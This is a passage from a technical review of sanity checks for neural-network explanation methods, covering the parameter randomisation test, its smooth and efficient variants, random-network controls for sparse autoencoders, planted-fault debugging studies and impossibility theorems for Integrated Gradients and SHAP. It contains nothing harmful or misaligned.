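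Skip connections preserve even more. A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers and adds it back to their output. If only the bypassed layers have random weights, the network is roughly

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the random weights and $B$ for what arrives through the skip connection. Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34. The 1,000 class scores remained strongly related to the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. They could also split the map into its two parts. The part that came through the random layer changed a lot, but it was weaker than the part that came through the skip connection, which stayed almost the same. A method that gave a completely new map here would be exaggerating the change in the network.

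This is a strong objection to randomising single layers, but a weaker one to the cascading test, which starts with the output layer. Hedström and colleagues tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 during the cascade and found that it fell to chance, about 0.001, as soon as the cascade had randomised its first layer.

Binder and colleagues offer a theorem about large activations in ReLU networks without skip connections. Suppose a unit has weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and receives two groups of non-negative inputs, where every input in the large group is at least $K$ times every input in the small group. The theorem concerns the probability that the small group contributes at least as much to the unit as the large group.

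The simplest case has one input of 3 and one of 1, so $K = 3$. The contributions are $3w_1$ and $w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the random weights. If the large input's contribution is positive, the pair $(w_1, w_2)$ lies in the right half of the plane, and every direction in that half is equally likely. The small input contributes at least as much when $w_2 \ge 3w_1$. This condition covers a wedge of about 18 of the 180 degrees, so its probability is about 0.10.

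For groups of any size, the bound is the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution:

$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

$|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of inputs in the small and large groups. With equal numbers and $K = 3$, this gives 0.10 again. The printed theorem gives this as the probability that the large group's contribution is positive and the small group at least matches it. The proof gives it as the probability that the small group at least matches the large group's contribution, conditional on that contribution being positive. The probability that both happen is half that, about 0.05. Both figures are upper limits, because the inputs may differ by more than a factor of $K$.

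The effect weakens if small inputs greatly outnumber large ones. With nine times as many small inputs and $K = 3$, the first probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks, and the estimates were low. Parts of the image that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually still dominate the random layers above, and tend to stand out in the map.

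The theorem concerns the size of a contribution more than its sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a region can stay prominent but change from evidence for a class to evidence against it. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worst for unsigned maps. Their argument is a good reason not to expect unsigned similarity to fall to zero, but it doesn't explain how a signed map could stay nearly identical.

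A map that survives randomisation for a good reason may still not be useful. *Playing the network backward* describes an attribution map as the sum of the attribution carried along many routes from the output back to the pixels. It proves, under certain assumptions, that randomisation drastically changes which routes carry the attribution, even when the final map stays similar. Adding up the routes at each pixel loses the information about the weights. The paper concludes that such a map is inadequate for debugging a model.

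Binder and colleagues have a more basic doubt about whether the test relates to any practical use, since nobody deploys a network with random top layers. The coding error described earlier is a counterexample, because it resets some of a network's weights.

### Two repaired versions

The smooth version of the test from Hedström and colleagues is meant to remove the advantage of noisy methods. It adds random noise $\eta_i$ to the image $N$ times, averages the resulting maps for the trained network $M$ and for the randomised network $M'$, and compares the averages:

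$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N S(x + \eta_i; M),\ \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N S(x + \eta_i; M')\right)$$

Here the similarity measure $\rho$ is SSIM. The results changed little beyond $N = 50$, so they recommend $N = 50$. They also randomised the layers from the input upwards, to stop trained lower layers from passing their features on to randomised layers.

Averaging made the maps of gradient-based methods look more similar before and after randomisation, but it hardly changed the similarity for Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

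Hedström and colleagues see this as support for Binder and colleagues' theory, and the direction of the change fits it. But averaging over 50 noisy images removed only about a tenth of the gap between methods, so most of it seems to have another cause. Adding more noise to the images might remove more of the gap. However, Hedström and colleagues point out that noisiness is arguably a property of the method. Users see the noisy map, so a test that cleans it up first may evaluate a map they will never use.

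Reversing the order of the layers, so that randomisation starts at the input, had a clearer effect. SSIM generally fell faster for all the methods, and Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP no longer seemed nearly independent of the weights. Hedström and colleagues prefer this order because it disrupts the network more thoroughly. But starting with the lower layers hides Guided Backpropagation's main defect, that it ignores the upper layers.

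Their efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the attributions of each map into 100 bins by value and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the attributions are spread evenly over the bins:

$$\xi = -\sum_{b=1}^{100} p_b \log p_b, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi\big(S(x; M')\big) - \xi\big(S(x; M)\big)}{\xi\big(S(x; M)\big)}$$

$p_b$ is the share of attributions in bin $b$. A higher score counts as better because a fully random network should have a more disordered map. For example, if a trained network's map has half its attributions in one bin and a quarter in each of two others, its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the random network's map spreads its attributions evenly over four bins, its entropy is 2 bits, and the score is $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$.

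This version needs only two maps per image, and a generator of random maps should score about zero because the entropy of its maps doesn't change. But entropy depends only on how many attributions fall into each bin, not on where they are in the image. If the highlighted area moved from the bird to the branch and kept the same values, the score would still be zero.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP with the ε-rule, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

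Hedström and colleagues compared the three versions using MetaQuantus, a framework some of them had developed earlier. It checks whether a test's scores stay stable when the image or network changes slightly, and whether they react when the change is disruptive. A perfect test scores 1. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the efficient version came first nine times, the smooth version seven times and the original never. The average scores were much closer, at about 0.65, 0.62 and 0.61. Since MetaQuantus measures consistency, a test could score well while consistently measuring the wrong thing.

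### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Klotz and colleagues provide the most useful outside evaluation of the efficient version. They used MetaQuantus to compare ten ways of evaluating explanations on three sets of satellite images. The efficient randomisation test scored 0.68, level with the second-best measure and behind only a test of how stable maps are under small changes to the image, which scored 0.79. They then used the test to score five methods and a generator of random maps, where higher is better:

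| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GradCAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random maps | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records the change in output. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on partly covered copies of the image. GradCAM ranks best on one dataset and DeepLIFT on the other two. On every dataset, random maps beat at least one real method, though sometimes by only 0.01. So even a fairly consistent test can produce a ranking that nobody should use to choose a method.

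In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) ran the original, smooth and efficient versions of the randomisation test on 90 networks. These were VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny models trained on three subsets of ImageNet and saved at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. For GradCAM, all three tests gave scores at or near zero, whatever the model's accuracy. They attribute this to the noise of gradient-based methods and conclude that the tests aren't suited to GradCAM.

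That conclusion is doubtful, because they treat a low score as good in all three tests. This is right for the original and smooth versions, where a score near zero means the map changed completely. In the efficient version, Hedström and colleagues define a rise in entropy as the good result, so a score near zero means only that the entropy stayed about the same. The near-zero scores may therefore reflect a clear pass on two tests and a neutral result on the third. Noise is also unlikely to explain GradCAM's result, because its maps are coarse and smooth.

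Göller and colleagues also tested CRAFT, a method that explains predictions in terms of recurring visual concepts instead of single pixels. In the smooth test, its explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny depended less on the weights as the networks became more accurate. If this holds for other methods, a test result for one network may not apply even to the same architecture at another stage of training.

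### Rejecting methods without ranking them

The critics don't reject the idea behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with a method that is independent of it. Binder and colleagues say their results don't contradict the principle that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They want researchers to use the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues took a similar position in 2018.

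A yes-or-no test still needs a rule for how much change is enough. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested changed at least somewhat, and concluded that they all pass. Guided Backpropagation also passes by that standard, and the test rejects little besides edge detectors and other procedures that never use the network. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that a carefully performed test may be too weak to separate existing methods. A stricter rule would need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the similarity measure, the network and the task.

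The test is more useful when the purpose of the map determines which layers to randomise. Someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another can randomise only the top layers, keep the signs of the attributions, and use images that contain more than one object. If a method's maps stay nearly the same after randomisation on several such tasks, that is good reason to reject the method for that purpose, because noise would make the maps less alike and a correct map would change with the decision.

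## Where is the test used now, and is a method that passes it useful?

Papers on new attribution methods now often include the parameter randomisation test, and researchers have adapted it to object detectors and language models. A pass shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights. A method can pass and still be little help to most users, who want to find a fault in a network or to know what would happen if a feature changed.

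### A routine check for new methods

A typical recent case is the Hindered Transformer, an image classifier that Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed to be easier to explain, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. An ordinary vision transformer mixes information between image patches at every layer, which makes it hard to tell how much each patch contributed. The Hindered Transformer largely stops this exchange and computes each class score as a sum of contributions from single patches, which its saliency map shows. This design lowers accuracy on ImageNet to 75.0%, compared with 83.6% for a standard transformer of the same type.

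Jeanneret and colleagues ran the cascading test and measured both the rank correlation and the ordinary correlation with the original map. Both were below 0.5 and levelled off as the cascade went on. Jeanneret and colleagues take this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test can't show that, because a generator of random maps would have scored even better. The better argument for their map is that its values add up to the class score by construction, although they had to spread some constant terms evenly over the patches to achieve this.

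### Object detectors

An object detector gives each object in a photo a class and a box, so a user can ask for a map of the class score or of any of the box's four coordinates. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation and IG on three detectors, each with and without SmoothGrad. They judged 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomised network's map looked like an edge detector's output. A map gained or lost a point on each criterion and got a bonus point for meeting at least one, so the best possible score was 7:

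| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | IG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

Guided Backpropagation passed on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and that detector has none. The plain gradient also passed in 2018. On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights left a checkerboard pattern in the maps. SSIM stayed high for Guided Backpropagation because the pattern looked similar before and after randomisation, even though its centre moved.

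It is also unclear which combinations passed. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that all the methods pass the parameter test, but elsewhere that Faster R-CNN fails it. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the parameter and label tests, but they ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained on sonar images of marine litter, and every method passed it. The study is a useful warning that results for classifiers may not carry over to detectors, but it is too small and inconsistent to rank them.

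### Language models with random weights

For language models, researchers have mostly applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations $x$ of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The $d_j$ are the directions, and for any given word almost all of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. Each entry in the list is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept that the model uses, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

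Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same overall size
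- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- a noise control, which gives each word a new random embedding every time it occurs.

They then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, read passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of it. Llama then judged, from the description alone, whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

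For the largest Pythia model, results from the trained version overlapped with those from the randomised versions at the layers tested, while the noise control was near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest model, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

This can be read as a failure of the scores. If latents from a network that has learned nothing get good scores, a good score isn't evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned. But the autoencoder may also have worked correctly. A random network still transforms its input, and the autoencoder may be describing that transformation accurately.

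A short calculation supports the second reading. Suppose the word embeddings are already sums of a few concepts, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, trained or random, gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The random layer changes the directions but not the list of concepts $z$, so an autoencoder can find the same concepts after the layer as before it. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear parts of the network. Heap and colleagues experimented with small random networks that include ReLUs and found signs that such networks can even make their input look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

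The latents themselves did differ. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. It is easy to describe, but it detects the word rather than its meaning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

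Both readings therefore seem right. The experiment also differs from the 2018 test, in which Adebayo and colleagues compared two explanations. Heap and colleagues compared the scores of two sets of explanations. Their result counts against the scores, and they say it doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find learned concepts in trained models.

### Later controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the problem beyond saliency maps. It lists attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate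 and testing it against a stated alternative, such as a network with random weights.

Some methods do pass this kind of control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful groups of words directly in a model's raw activations, without an autoencoder, and repeated the search on randomly initialised copies of three models:

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Features above 0.75 in the random copy |
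| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random copies still score above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between word embeddings that survive the random layers. The same effect appears in the calculation above, but here it is too weak to hide the difference. A separate search without predefined concepts found one candidate in 600 attempts on the random copies, a meaningless group that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". The comparison used only one random copy of each model.

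Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the directions $d_j$ stay fixed at random values. In a "soft" version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more. In a third, the part that decides when each latent is active is random. For one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B and one common type of autoencoder, they report:

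| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions ("soft") | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, the researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. On automatic descriptions like those in Heap and colleagues' study, the soft version scored about 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90.

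Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that the random versions match the trained one. That slightly overstates the result, because they take the best random version for each measure, and no single version matches on all of them. Across their experiments, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. "Nearly random" is also a loose description, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to any other direction, including that of a real concept. But when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. So the main point stands, and these measures provide little evidence about whether an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues regard their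 result as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders.

Another check is whether the same latent reappears when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data but different random seeds. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Latents that almost never reappeared were more often about spelling or punctuation. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable latents. Removing them also damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when four times as many were removed. But the unstable latents weren't pure noise, because as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run.

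### Which planted faults do saliency maps reveal?

None of this tests whether an explanation helps anyone. For saliency maps, the most direct evidence is still the 2020 paper on debugging, in which Adebayo and colleagues planted four kinds of fault and compared 15 attribution methods:

| Fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading background | All birds in front of sky, all dogs in front of bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
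| Wrong labels | 10% of the training labels swapped | Maps looked much the same whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Reset weights | Layers randomised from the output down | Guided Backpropagation and related methods missed resets in the higher layers |
| Unfamiliar images | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked normal, but for most methods the pixel ranking was unrelated |

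The clearest success was in detecting the misleading background. The network had learned this background, since it could tell empty sky from empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the background. On structural similarity (SSIM), IG scored 0.70, the plain gradient 0.62 and Guided Backpropagation 0.58, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

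They also used a second, more lenient reference, on which every method scored at least 0.78 and one of the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest, at 0.98. This reference mainly measures consistency, because they built it partly from each method's own map of the background without an animal.

The methods that failed the randomisation test did about as well here as those that passed. A version of LRP that ignores the higher layers scored 0.69, almost the same as IG. As in the occlusion tests, a method that fails the randomisation test can still find the pixels that matter.

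For wrong labels, the SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. Similar maps could be correct for some images, because a network can still classify a mislabelled image by what it shows. But whether or not the maps are correct, they don't help a developer find the mislabelled images.

IG had the same mixed result on unfamiliar images as it had with randomised weights. For the same image of a piece of clothing, the IG maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits had an SSIM of 0.69 but a rank correlation of −0.003. A developer who only looked at the maps could easily conclude that the digit network was working normally.

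### What people relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photos of dogs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings include these:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
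| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the networks with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar dog breeds, but mostly because the predictions were wrong and rarely because of the map. The misleading background was the fault that the maps could reveal, and most participants noticed that the map highlighted something unexpected. But they didn't reject this network as clearly as the other faulty ones. With IG maps, its median rating was 3, the same as for the network without a fault.

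Adebayo and colleagues point out a limit of the study. Most people can recognise a dog breed and so can check the predictions themselves, but a doctor reading a difficult scan may have to rely more on the map. The planted background was also an easy test of the methods, because the researchers knew what they had planted and could measure whether the map covered it. Someone who doesn't already suspect the background has to notice the problem and then decide that it matters.

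### Why IG can do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer a more specific question, namely how the output changes when one feature changes somewhat and the others stay fixed. For example, a refused loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, or a radiologist might ask whether the network's diagnosis depends on a watermark in the scan.

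They prove that no method that is both complete, as defined earlier, and linear can reliably answer such questions if the model could be any of a rich enough set of functions. Linear here means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP are both complete and linear.

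Models with a single feature are enough to see the problem. By completeness, the attribution must be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Here are four models with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | If the feature rises slightly above 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing changes |
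| Rises to 2 at $x = 1$, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Falls from 1 to ½ at $x = 1$, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

An attribution of 1 is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in the model's output. The no-change case is the ReLU example that showed why the plain gradient isn't enough. An attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect, though people do draw that conclusion in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results.

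Suppose a user sees an attribution of 1 and has to say whether the output would rise or fall. If they answer "fall" with probability $q$, they are right with probability $1 - q$ for the model that rises steadily and $q$ for the model that falls after $x = 1$. The two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if the user had ignored the attribution and flipped a coin. The theorem extends this to any two ways in which the output could respond to a feature:

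$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right across all models that respond one way, and sensitivity is the user's lowest chance of being right across all models that respond the other way.

More features don't help, because a model with many features may still use only one of them. Linearity and completeness then give that feature the entire difference between the two outputs, and the same four shapes are possible. The proof needs a set of models that can combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

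### How often does it go wrong?

The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't show that IG is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result for the average case, and an example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose the models are $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is 1. Raising $x$ slightly raises the output if $a$ is above 0.5. If the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8 with equal weight, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 2.78. For the roughly 31% of models with $a$ between 0.5 and 2.78, the attribution is negative even though raising $x$ slightly would raise the output.

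With 0.8 as the only baseline, the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.56. The sign is then wrong for only about 2% of the models. This contradicts the published result, which gives an error rate between 25% and 50% whenever the average of the squared baselines is between ½ and 1. The result seems to need a further condition, such as that the baselines average zero. The two cases also show that the attribution is a better guide to the model's behaviour near the input when the baseline is close to the input.

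The experiments suggest that real networks have the problem too. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP performed close to chance on both tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

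The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each "feature" was a single pixel. Few people want to know what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter, and the effect on the output is usually tiny. In tabular data, a feature might be someone's income, and users do want to know what happens if that changes slightly.

### Questions that attributions can answer

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value gives the feature's weight. The user still has to know the baseline. If an applicant's income is below the baseline, a negative attribution can mean that more income would help.

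Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient can be used to determine without error whether a model is sensitive to that feature, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the input, but IG also depends on the output at a baseline that may be far away. The gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes.

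For most other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again. A lender can find out whether a higher credit score would help by raising the score in the data and looking at the new output. This takes one run for each value and requires no theory of attribution. It works less well when nobody knows which feature to test, as with a photo, which has far too many combinations of pixels to try. A saliency map could still suggest where to look, and changing that part of the image would show whether the network depends on it.

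The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Suppose the applicant wants to know what a credit score of 700 would do, and the lender uses the same application with a score of 700 as the baseline. All the other features equal their baseline values and get zero attribution, so by completeness the credit score's attribution is the difference between the two outputs. IG then gives the correct answer, but the lender could have got the same number by running the model on both applications and subtracting.
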